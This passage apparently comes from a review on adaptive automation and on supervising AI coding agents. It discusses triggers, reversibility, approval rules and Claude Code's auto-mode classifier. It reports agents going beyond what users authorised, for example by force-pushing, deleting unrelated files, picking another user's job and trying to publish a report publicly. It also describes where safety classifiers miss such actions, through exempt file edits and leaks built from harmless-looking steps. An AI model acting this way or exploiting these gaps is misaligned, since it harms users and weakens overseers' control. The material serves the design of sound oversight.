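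Switching can also disturb the measurement. In Freeman's vigilance task, the index stayed between 5.7 and 5.9 when lines appeared at a constant high rate, but ranged from 7 to 9 when the rate kept changing. A trigger that treats a rise in the index as engagement may therefore be partly detecting the effect of its own last change. People at the constant high rate also had higher index values than people at the constant low rate but detected a smaller share of the targets, so a higher index did not mean better performance.

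Frequent switching can improve performance while wearing out the operator. In the NASA test, frequent switching under negative feedback was evidence that the index worked, but an operator would have to cope with those changes. In one small experiment that Prinzel and colleagues describe, nine people tracked a cursor while control changed every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They tracked best on the 15-second cycle but rated it as significantly more work. Tracking is also unusually well suited to rapid switching, because the cursor's position shows people all they need to resume.

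The standard engineering remedy for rapid switching is to use two thresholds. Suppose a machine rates workload from 0 to 100 every ten seconds and automates a task whenever the score is above 70. The scores are 68, 71, 69, 72, 68, 71, 66, 58 and 49. With this single threshold, control changes six times in the first minute, although the person's workload has hardly changed. If the machine instead takes over above 70 but returns the task only below 50, it takes over at the second reading and returns the task at the last, so control changes twice.

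Two thresholds do not prevent frequent changes when the score swings widely. Readings of 75, 45, 74 and 46 would change the level every time. A minimum dwell time limits this by keeping each level in force for a set period after a change. With a minimum of 60 seconds, the level can change at most once a minute. A mistaken change would also last at least a minute, so the operator needs a way to override it immediately.

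Freeman's vigilance study had a partial version of these protections. The lines appeared 20 times a minute while the index was within 0.4 standard deviations of the baseline, 60 times when it fell below that band and six times when it rose above it. Small fluctuations around the baseline therefore didn't change the pace. But the pace returned to normal as soon as the index re-entered the band, so an index hovering at the edge could still cause repeated changes. Feigh and colleagues noticed a similar gap across the field, where researchers had discussed what should start a change much more than how long it should last or what should end it.

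Another remedy is to act only on clear readings. In a route-planning simulator for uncrewed aircraft, Afergan (2014) triggered a change only when the confidence level of the estimate of the user's state was high. The system also altered only parts of the display that the user had no reason to monitor, so a mistaken change would cause little confusion.

### When the person supervises an AI agent

Most developers won't wear electrodes while they approve shell commands. Even a perfect measure of workload would not settle what an agent should do when its supervisor is overloaded. In the tracking experiments, the computer took over the joystick, a job it could do reliably. The equivalent here would be to let the agent act without approval. But approval requests are for actions that a designer or user thought a person should review, such as deleting remote branches. The agent would gain authority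 over dangerous actions when nobody was likely to notice a mistake, so the NASA loop's basic rule of giving a busier person more automation should not carry over to approvals.

High workload could instead change how the agent communicates. Feigh and colleagues describe the Communications Scheduler, which detected when soldiers were under high workload. It then sorted their incoming messages and delivered only some of them immediately, leaving the soldiers to fetch the rest when they had time. An agent could likewise hold a non-urgent question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer.

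When the aim is to time the agent's questions, it does not matter why the supervisor is busy. If she is on the phone with an angry customer, a question about test files can wait, even though the call has nothing to do with the agent. The cause matters only if the aim is to relieve her of work, because the agent cannot take the call. The older experiments rarely had to make this distinction because their participants had only a few tasks, and the computer controlled all of them.

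Deciding when to ask a question also requires less accuracy than deciding when to grant authority. Feigh and colleagues cite 2005 models whose predictions of whether people were interruptible matched those people's own reports 78% of the time. An agent relying on these models would be wrong more than one time in five. Many supervisors would tolerate that if the only consequence were a badly timed question, but the same error rate would be unacceptable if each mistake let a deletion through.

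The closed loop never had to handle an absent operator. Under negative feedback, low engagement returns work to the operator, who is sitting in front of the screen. A program that treated a lack of keystrokes as low engagement would send more decisions to someone who had gone to lunch. It might also interrupt someone who was carefully reading a long proposed change.

The number of requests waiting for an answer is a more practical measure. The program already has this number, which is close to what Rouse's computer counted in 1979. It cannot show whether the supervisor is overwhelmed or away, but in both cases the agents should hold off on new work that will need her approval. If she runs several agents, they could stop taking on such work when six requests are waiting and resume when only two remain. The gap between the thresholds keeps them from producing a new request each time she clears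 one.

Review time, the interval between a request and the answer, is harder to interpret. A quick approval may mean that she did not read the request, or that she has seen the same harmless command 50 times. A slow one may mean that she read carefully or took a break. The average also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose she takes two seconds to review a test run and 20 to review a deletion. Her average is 11 seconds with five of each, but 3.8 seconds with nine test runs and one deletion, although she is just as careful. The program would need a baseline for each person and each kind of request, and there would rarely be enough deletions to establish one.

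Review time is also a performance trigger, so it responds late, as Scerbo complained of such triggers. By the time the average has fallen, she may already have approved something without reading it. And if she learns that quick answers bring restrictions, she can wait a few seconds before clicking without reading any more.

Claude Code's auto mode returns to prompting the supervisor after repeated blocks. This trigger looks similar, but the blocks are evidence about the agent rather than the supervisor, so she starts receiving questions however busy she is.

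At work, a record of how long an employee looks at each request is also a record of her diligence, and her employer could use it in a performance review or after an accident. Any measure of the supervisor raises this objection, though it hardly came up in the laboratory, where participants had agreed to be recorded for an hour or so. Brain or heart data would be far more intrusive than viewing times and would reveal stress unrelated to the agent. The anxiety that Johnson reports with performance triggers would probably be worse if a manager could see the scores.

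Developers can get some of the benefit without monitoring by using information that people already give. Feigh and colleagues mention phones that go silent when the calendar shows an appointment. An agent could likewise check the supervisor's calendar, or a "busy until three" status that she sets herself, and hold its routine questions until she is free. A busy supervisor may forget to set the status, but then the agent would only interrupt her as it does now.

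## Using the risk and reversibility of an action as the trigger

A program can lower an agent's autonomy because of what the agent is about to do. A supervising developer's calendar can help the agent choose when to ask about deleting a branch, but whether it needs to ask depends on what the branch contains. The developer gains nothing from approving a test run, even on a free afternoon, but she still wants to make decisions about her colleagues' work when she is overloaded. The proposed action serves as a trigger, like the critical events that triggered automation in aircraft, except that the program can inspect the action before it happens. Most of the evidence on this trigger comes from companies' figures about their own agents and a few independent tests, rather than from experiments with operators.

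### Four properties of an action

The more likely harm is often the smaller one. An agent that deletes a folder of compiled files is certain to destroy something, but the developer can compile the files again in a minute. An agent that changes the layout of a customer database will usually succeed, but a failure could take the business offline for a day.

An action's reversibility is separate from its severity. A one-hour outage of a hospital's booking system is serious even if the agent can restore the system completely. Nobody can unsend a misspelt email to one colleague, but the mistake is trivial. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) keeps reversibility and severity apart because an action may hurt people before anyone reverses it.

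Authorisation is the user's consent to an action. If she asks an agent to permanently delete a branch and names it, asking her to confirm wastes her time. An agent can also take a harmless, easily reversed action that she never agreed to, such as logging in with a password it came across. OpenAI says that the reviewing model that stands in for the user in Codex may approve low-risk actions, but may approve a high-risk action only if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

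### What makes an action reversible

Whether a command can be undone depends on the situation as well as the command. In Git, a version-control program, "git reset --hard" returns the project's files to a recorded version. A developer can recover her latest work if she has committed it, or recorded it in the project's history, but otherwise the command destroys it. The consequences of a push, which uploads commits to a server, depend on the destination. Pushing a company's code to its private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one lets strangers copy it.

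Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed version. They use these conditions to sort agents' tools into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example from their draft labels |
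|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Viewing the changes prepared for a commit |
| Restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify | Making a commit |
| Compensable | A known further step with a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Creating a database table |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Clearing the list of changes prepared for a commit |
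| Irreversible | No recovery exists | Never act alone | Running a query that changes a database |

The researchers' own tests show how a label can fail. One way to undo a commit is to move the branch back one step. When a colleague had committed after the agent, this took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added since, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. In another test, the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost text from a richer editor.

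These were small tests on invented files, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The labels are also very uncertain. Sufi rated 148 of the tools himself, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an agent can estimate the probability p that an action will cause harm and the loss L if it does. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks a perfect reviewer, who refuses every harmful action and allows every harmless one, the only loss is the burden of asking, k. The agent should therefore ask when p × L is greater than k.

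Reversibility affects L, the loss that remains after the best available recovery. Authorisation mainly affects p, because the user is less likely to regret an action she described exactly. Authorisation also limits the rule, because a low average loss does not entitle an agent to use a colleague's password.

In an invented example, p is 0.001 and k is 0.25 minutes, the 15 seconds the developer needs to read and answer a prompt. An edit that would take 5 minutes to repair has an average loss of 0.001 × 5, or 0.005 minutes, so the agent should proceed. A deletion that would lose the developer 10,000 minutes, about four working weeks, has an average loss of 10 minutes. That is 40 times the time needed to answer a prompt, so the agent should ask.

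The agent may have a third option, which is to take a snapshot, a saved copy of the current state, before the deletion. Suppose this takes 0.1 minutes and restoring the copy would reduce the loss from the deletion to 20 minutes. The average time lost is then 0.1 + 0.001 × 20, or 0.12 minutes, less than half the time lost by asking.

| Loss without a snapshot | Proceed | Ask | Take a snapshot and proceed |
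|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.005 | 0.25 | At least 0.1 |
| 10,000 minutes | 10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

For the small edit, the snapshot isn't worthwhile because it takes 20 times as long as the average loss it guards against. For the deletion, it is better than asking as long as p is below 0.0075 and the copy can be restored without further damage. If a colleague adds three hours of work before anyone notices the mistake, and restoring the snapshot wipes out that work, the loss is 200 minutes instead of 20. The average time lost then rises to 0.3 minutes, and asking becomes the better choice.

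Nobody can say whether a given shell command has a 0.001 or a 0.0005 chance of causing harm. This hardly matters for the large deletion, where asking is right unless p is below 0.000025, or for the small edit, where asking is right only if p is above 0.05. But when the possible loss is near 250 minutes, the average loss from not asking is about equal to the time lost by asking, so the right choice depends on a guess at p. A product can therefore do fairly well with broad categories of action, provided that it puts actions that could cause very large losses in the right category. The calculation also changes if the reviewer misses some harmful actions, because part of the average loss, p × L, remains after she has answered.

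### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses categories and a classifier model's judgement instead of calculating a loss. According to Anthropic, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately, as do commands that match the user's narrower allow-rules. Anthropic also lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the developer can review them through version control. This exemption assumes that the rule's L is small.

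Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and starting subagents to handle part of the task. The classifier first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the quick check, so the program seldom needs the slower one.

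The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised, when Anthropic included both. It also blocked actions that users had plainly requested when Anthropic removed the user's messages as well.

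The missing results limit what the classifier can check. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

More than 20 default rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, run untrusted code, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. The classifier has to judge an action by its effect. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script as well as the harmless-looking command that starts it. Some routine steps that would otherwise match a rule are exempt, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

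After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the restriction, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the program goes back to prompting the user, or stops if the run is unattended. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also denies an action when its server returns no decision on it, for example because the check timed out.

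### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier had blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees. It had missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused at the time or the company had identified afterwards. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones, so adding the second stage prevents most needless interruptions but lets through a larger share of overeager actions. Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

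The effect of these rates on a user depends on how often her agent tries something dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the classifier would miss about two of the ten dangerous ones and block about 40 harmless ones. Roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may start overriding them without much thought.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. In one case, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Authorisation was therefore harder to judge than harm, and Anthropic had found no change to the classifier's instructions that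 fixed this without causing more problems than it solved.

Later changes gave the classifier more of the context on which reversibility depends. Anthropic reports that by August 2026 the classifier received the repository's status before a command that might discard uncommitted work, and checked whether a push was going to a public, private or trusted destination. Anthropic had also decided that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after a round of improvements, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% is not an update of the 17%.

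By October the rules had an explicit order, set out in Anthropic's configuration guide. Hard rules block an action whatever the user says. Softer rules block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user has described the exact action. For example, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. Other rules have become looser. In March the classifier blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch, but it now allows them in the repository where the agent is working.

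According to the same guide, the classifier that checks a push's destination assumes that a repository is private unless the repository's host and name suggest otherwise or the classifier can see evidence to the contrary in the conversation. When Claude Code itself sends the classifier's request, the classifier can't see the output of a command that looks up the repository's visibility. It could therefore treat a public repository with an ordinary name as private unless the user had mentioned that it was public. Anthropic has also replaced the model behind the classifier since March, so the 17% applies to an older model working under older rules.

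Anthropic studied real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model scored the actions from 0 to 10 for severity and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for them. Unrequested actions with a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own modes, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more often for minor reasons, that would lower the auto mode percentage even if auto mode were no safer.

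### When the request is vague

An independent test found much higher error rates on requests that left the agent to work out what it was allowed to change. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts about cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each simulated system contained items that the user had authorised the agent to change and similar ones that it had to leave alone. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions.

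Part of this came from the exemption for project files. When the agent could not find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the project file that listed the jobs. The classifier never reviewed these edits, though it might have blocked the command. In this simulation, editing the file counted as changing the jobs, and it is unclear how many real projects work that way. OpenAI's Codex has a similar gap because its reviewing agent judges requests to leave the sandbox, but the main agent can write to files in the workspace without such a request.

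The classifier also performed poorly on the actions it did review. It missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones. Without checks, the same agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely, and auto mode raised that share only to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their prompts to be difficult while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. In both results, though, consent is the weak point. When a request could cover several targets, the agent would do better to ask the user which one she means before composing a command. She can answer easily, whereas the classifier has to infer the answer from what she has already said.

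### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

Snapshots reduce the loss from a mistake but not its probability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows why they are needed. It collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of cases and deleted them in 39%, and the remaining 17% were leaks of secrets.

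Among the cases whose outcome was clear from the reports, 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they recovered in a minute, so the 40% probably overstates how often such accidents are permanent. Still, 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project folder, where the project's version control gives no protection.

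Some of the accidents would have been hard to predict from the command. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell expands "~" to that directory's path. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent that does not notice the damage will not restore a snapshot, so the surrounding program also has to show it what changed.

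Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that does this. It stages the agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the real files alone until the user accepts them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists the files the command created, changed or deleted, so that the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS instead stops a command that tries to open a protected file, such as a login key, and asks the user. If she does not answer in time, it denies access.

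The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program for tidying code also deleted the documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the job. One script, for example, copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three tasks, because they were only staged. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks, and in the other it became suspicious and asked first.

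The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was conspicuous. In a large project, a command may change hundreds of files for good reasons, and both the agent and the user could easily overlook one bad deletion. On 112 ordinary file tasks, YoloFS reduced requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate. But a program approved all of those requests, so the experiment does not show whether people would review a batch of staged changes more carefully than single prompts.

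A rollback also needs to restore the agent's context, meaning the text it is working from, as well as the files. *Revisable by Design*, a 2026 paper on interrupting agents, distinguishes this context from the state of the world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the world. If it restores the files but not the context, the agent may go on as though its changes were still in place. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores files and context together and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent does not repeat it.

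Restoring a snapshot can't undo a hotel booking or a bank transfer, because these happen on someone else's computers. Database research has an older remedy, which is to take a compensating action, such as cancelling the booking. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that apply this to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for an "undo agent" to reverse.

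Users of such systems can check the recovery plan only after the agent has acted. Before the agent makes a call, *POLAR* looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and rejects the call if it seems too hard to reverse. The cost rule needs this order because L is useful only if the agent has an estimate of it before deciding.

Compensation works only if the other service allows it. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes ordinary language, proposes that services offer an undo operation for each request and state its conditions, such as a time limit, in their response. A cloud company might let an agent cancel a rented server without refunding the payment. When one request leads to others, the earliest deadline applies to all of them. If an agent books a hotel that allows cancellation within 24 hours and a train that allows it within two, the supervisor has two hours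 to undo the whole trip.

Few systems offer anything like this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works and the ability to reverse effects outside the agent's own system in even fewer.

### Where undo and single-action checks fail

Nobody can undo a disclosure. Deleting a public post does not make its readers forget it, and a company that changes a leaked password still cannot find out for certain who copied it. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent's upload of a report to a company drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. Restoring a snapshot would not have helped, because publishing the report would not have changed the local copy. An agent therefore has to ask before disclosing information, or refrain, however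 good its backups are.

Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent can leak a customer list by reading it and then fetching a web page whose address includes the list's contents. A check applied to each action separately may allow both.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that requires approval before an agent contacts a destination that is not on an approved list, if the agent has already read any data in that session. They replayed recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But the improvement came entirely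 from treating web fetches as possible leaks. When the researchers counted fetches as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18 attacks.

Losses can build up in a similar way when each step removes some of the protection against mistakes. Suppose a database has five backups and an agent that needs disk space deletes them one at a time. Each of the first four deletions seems to do little harm because another copy remains. After the fifth, a mistake in the database that would have taken 20 minutes to repair could take weeks. The program would have to recalculate L after every deletion and count the backups as protection for the database rather than as separate files.

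The agent may also misjudge whose resource it is changing. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel her job on a shared cluster, and the agent chose the job with the closest-looking name, which could have belonged to someone else. An agent that makes this mistake will assign low values to both p and L, so it will proceed under the cost rule. It needs to look up the job's owner in the cluster's records instead of guessing from the name.

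Auto mode's default rules are cautious here and block changes to shared jobs that the agent did not create. This requires a reliable record of what the agent did create. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent instructed to delete only its own files deleted all of the project's code. The surrounding program should therefore keep the record and check each deletion against it.

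## Deciding who may start a level change

When a program detects a risky command, somebody has to decide whether to change the agent's level of automation. The designer can let one party start a change and another make the final decision. For example, when Claude Code's approval prompt offers to switch the session to auto mode, the program starts the change, but it takes effect only if the developer accepts. Most designs follow one of four arrangements.

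| Arrangement | Who starts the change | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides | The person | The level stays the same | The developer presses Shift+Tab |
| The machine proposes and the person consents | The machine | The level stays the same | A prompt offers to switch to auto mode |
| The machine acts unless the person vetoes | The machine | The level changes | An agent announces that it will start editing in 30 seconds (invented) |
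| The machine decides | The machine | The level changes | Auto mode goes back to prompting after three blocks in a row |

A supervisor at her desk may hardly notice whether the agent needs her consent or only gives her a veto, because she can say yes or no either way. If she is at lunch, an agent that needs consent waits for her, while one that allows a veto goes ahead.

### Letting the person call the plays

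Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, based their case for letting the person start level changes on how people delegate to each other. A sports coach can call a play without directing every step because the players already know the play. Miller and Parasuraman proposed a "delegation interface" that works similarly. The person and the machine share a model of the work that divides each task into smaller ones, and the person can delegate at any level of the model. The researchers described a prototype for planning uninhabited aircraft missions.

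A coding agent could have a play for upgrading a software library. It would read the release notes, change the version number, repair whatever broke, run the tests and prepare a commit. The developer could call the whole play, call it but forbid changes to the payment code, or do the repairs herself and leave the rest to the agent. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller also separates what the automation does from its authority to act without prior approval. The developer could therefore delegate every step and still require the agent to ask before it commits.

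A play gives her more precise control than a session-wide permission mode. But somebody has to write the plays, and a coding agent gets many requests that nobody planned for.

Gloria Calhoun, who studied the control of uninhabited aircraft for the US Air Force, argued in 2022 for adaptable over adaptive automation. She and her colleagues had built an interface with four control modes, from manual control to high-level plays. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, the results were promising, but the participants wanted to use several modes within one task.

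Predictability is another reason to leave changes to the person. In 1994 Charles Billings and David Woods criticised adaptive automation for making systems less predictable. A pilot who expects to be flying by hand may find that the computer has taken over, or the reverse.

Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014), in *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, reviewed the evidence on adaptive automation for the control rooms of small nuclear reactors. They found that only delegation and the EEG engagement index consistently improved performance in the laboratory, and they considered the EEG index too intrusive for a control room. In two of the delegation studies, people performed better when the interface offered high-level plays, even in scenarios where they had to return to full manual control. This may be because the plays lightened their work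 without making them complacent.

### Choosing a level is also work

In 1993 the engineer Alex Kirlik argued that people may leave useful automation switched off because deciding whether it suits the situation, setting it up and monitoring it can take more effort than it saves. Suppose an autopilot would save an operator 30 seconds on a short task, but she needs 10 seconds to decide whether to use it, 15 to set it up and 10 to check the result. She would lose 5 seconds, so she is right to ignore it. A designer who sees only that she doesn't use the autopilot might wrongly conclude that she distrusts it or needs more training.

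Switching modes in Claude Code takes one or two keystrokes, but deciding whether to switch takes longer. To choose well, the developer has to predict what the agent will try to do over the next hour. The decision is worth making for a long task, but probably not for a two-minute one.

Earlier studies found that operators strongly preferred to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. Users of AI agents may not share this preference. At a low level of automation, the operators were steering or running the plant themselves, which people may enjoy and take pride in, whereas a developer is often approving commands that the agent wrote. Claude Code's users have mostly moved towards giving it more autonomy, as the spread of allow-rules shows.

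### When an answer would come too late

Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies automation and safety, argued that a machine should act by itself when a person cannot respond in time. His example was the rejected take-off. Pilots can abandon a take-off until the airliner reaches a speed they calculated beforehand. Above that speed, the aircraft may not be able to stop before the runway ends, so if an engine fails, the pilots normally continue the take-off.

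Suppose an engine fails at 70 metres per second, just below the critical speed, and the pilot needs two seconds to understand the warning and decide. The aircraft travels another 140 metres in that time and may pass the critical speed. If the machine had asked for permission to brake, a "yes" that was right when it asked would be wrong by the time the pilot answered. Inagaki argues for giving the machine authority during this brief period, but not for the whole flight.

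Some experimental evidence supports this. Le Blanc and Oxstrand cite a study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in which automation triggered by critical events improved performance during severe simulated accidents. They recommend such triggers for faults that leave the operator no time to respond.

The machine also has to be right about the emergency. A false engine warning could make it brake hard at high speed. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a 2026 paper, argues that even when a sensor correctly detects that a pilot is inattentive, that alone does not show that harm is likely or that the machine should intervene.

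Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, want a person to make the final decision when lives or safety are at stake. Their example is THAAD, a US missile-defence system that automates much of the information gathering and the choice of action but leaves people in control of carrying out the action. They would allow more automation of decisions only if its reliability were certain, which they consider rare. This conflicts with Inagaki's position only where waiting for the person is dangerous.

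AI agents seldom face a two-second deadline, but some delays can do harm. An agent may discover at night that it has published a password, and the longer the password stays public, the more likely a stranger is to copy it. If the agent can cancel the password itself, it shouldn't wait until morning for permission. A supervisor could keep the final say by giving permission beforehand for that one event.

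### Comparing the two in experiments

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) ran two experiments with simulated flight tasks. Participants simultaneously tracked a cursor, managed resources and watched an automated system for failures. Only the tracking task could switch between manual and automatic.

In the first experiment, half of the 40 students controlled the switching through their own EEG, and the other half received a copy of someone else's switches. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks, but students prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own EEG was in control.

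In the second experiment, half of the participants could press a button that automated the tracking for ten seconds. For the others, the automation again switched on and off at the same times, but they did not control it. The participants with the button managed resources worse and reported a higher workload. Since the automation was the same for both groups, the extra workload probably came from having to decide when to press the button. Participants who pressed it more often also tracked worse, but they may have pressed it more because they were already struggling.

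Bailey and colleagues then compared the people whose EEG controlled the switching with the people who had the button. They had expected the EEG group to perform better, but the only significant difference was that the button group reported a higher workload. The button was an unusually demanding form of adaptable automation because its effect lasted only ten seconds. A permission mode stays in force until the user changes it, so it should burden the user much less.

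Le Blanc and Oxstrand describe an experiment by Sauer, Nickel and Wastell in which adaptable automation did worse. People ran a simulated process plant either at a level of automation they chose themselves or at one of three fixed levels: manual control, advice from the machine, or machine action with the person's consent. Those who chose their own level performed worst in every situation except when the automation failed, when they did about as well as the people in the consent condition.

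The researchers' explanation, that people chose levels that were too low, cannot fully explain the result, because the people who chose their own level also did worse than those who had no automation. By choosing manual control, they should have been able to do as well as that group, unless the choosing itself distracted them. That possibility fits Kirlik's argument and Bailey's second experiment.

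Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had participants supervise several simulated autonomous vehicles. Participants were better at detecting changes and more confident in their decisions when they chose the level of automation themselves than when the machine changed it in response to their performance, but they also had a higher workload. The study had no condition with a fixed level, so it does not show whether either arrangement was better than never changing the level.

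The most detailed comparison is a driving study, *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022), in which 24 people drove a simulated car at a constant 100 kilometres an hour. The car had a slow steering setting, which made it easier to hold a straight line, and a fast one, which halved how far drivers had to turn the wheel in bends. In one condition, the car changed the setting at three fixed places. In another, the drivers changed it with a button, and an arrow on the dashboard recommended a change at the same three places.

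On the curved section, the drivers kept their lane better and reported less effort when the car made the changes. With the button, they made an average of 5.5 changes instead of three, and one person drove through all the bends in the slow setting. But 13 drivers preferred the button, and 11 preferred the automatic changes. Twelve ranked the automatic system first among the four steering systems they tried, but ten ranked it third or last.

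### Why the results conflict

The quality of the machine's trigger explains some of the disagreement. Melman and colleagues knew where the bends were, so the car could change its steering 100 metres before the first one. Their system did not reduce effort while drivers were overtaking, perhaps because the setting changed in the middle of a manoeuvre. Kidwell's machine had the harder task of inferring from people's performance when they needed help.

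Other studies also had weak triggers. Sauer and colleagues (2012) found that workload was higher when level changes were based on performance than when they were based on events or made by the person. Melman and colleagues mention that this may be because the trigger was too insensitive and the level seldom changed. They also describe an experiment in which the machine's changes raised workload because participants found its criteria confusing or inappropriate. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared a performance trigger with changes based only on elapsed time. Performance did not differ significantly, although the performance trigger changed the level more often.

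Results on workload are more consistent than results on performance. When the machine's trigger made sense to people, choosing the level themselves usually took extra effort. That extra effort matters most when they are already busy. Bailey's participants had three tasks at once, while a developer whose agent works in the background may have a quiet moment to change a setting.

The effect of the automation's reliability is less clear. Sauer's participants lost their disadvantage when the automation failed, which suggests that choosing the level is more useful when the automation is unreliable. Bailey and colleagues varied the reliability of the monitored system, but this did not affect the differences they reported between ways of starting a change. No experiment here varied the trigger, the workload and the reliability separately, so these explanations are still partly guesswork.

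People who have a choice also may not choose well. Sauer's participants chose too little automation, but in the experiment with the confusing trigger, people who controlled the level often chose the highest one and had little left to do. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used the automation no more accurately when they could choose how much it explained than when that amount was fixed.

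For an AI agent, a machine-started change looks best when its trigger is as reliable as a bend on a map. A push to a public repository is nearly that reliable if the program knows the repository is public. A judgement about whether the user has consented is far less reliable, because auto mode's classifier often got this wrong on vague requests. The driving result therefore gives little reason to let an agent decide that it deserves more authority.

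### Asking for consent and allowing a veto

Letting a person approve or refuse level changes that the machine suggests can hurt performance, even though the arrangement seems sensible. In an experiment by Kaber and Riley, a computer monitored people's performance on a secondary task and either suggested a change of level or imposed it. Both versions were better than manual control, but people performed better when the computer imposed the change. When they could refuse, they also did worse on the secondary task, which the researchers attributed to the work of evaluating each suggestion.

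A suggestion can also lead people to the wrong decision. Parasuraman and his co-authors describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants matched enemy targets with friendly artillery units. Some participants received recommendations, while others received only the information they needed to decide. Correct recommendations improved accuracy and saved time. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced accuracy, but wrong information did not. The harm was greater when recommendations were right 80% of the time than when they were right 60% of the time, probably because people relied more on the better system.

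A supervisor who sees "Switch to auto mode?" next to a harmless command could make the same mistake. A message that listed the last 20 commands and showed which of them auto mode would have allowed would let her judge the switch for herself.

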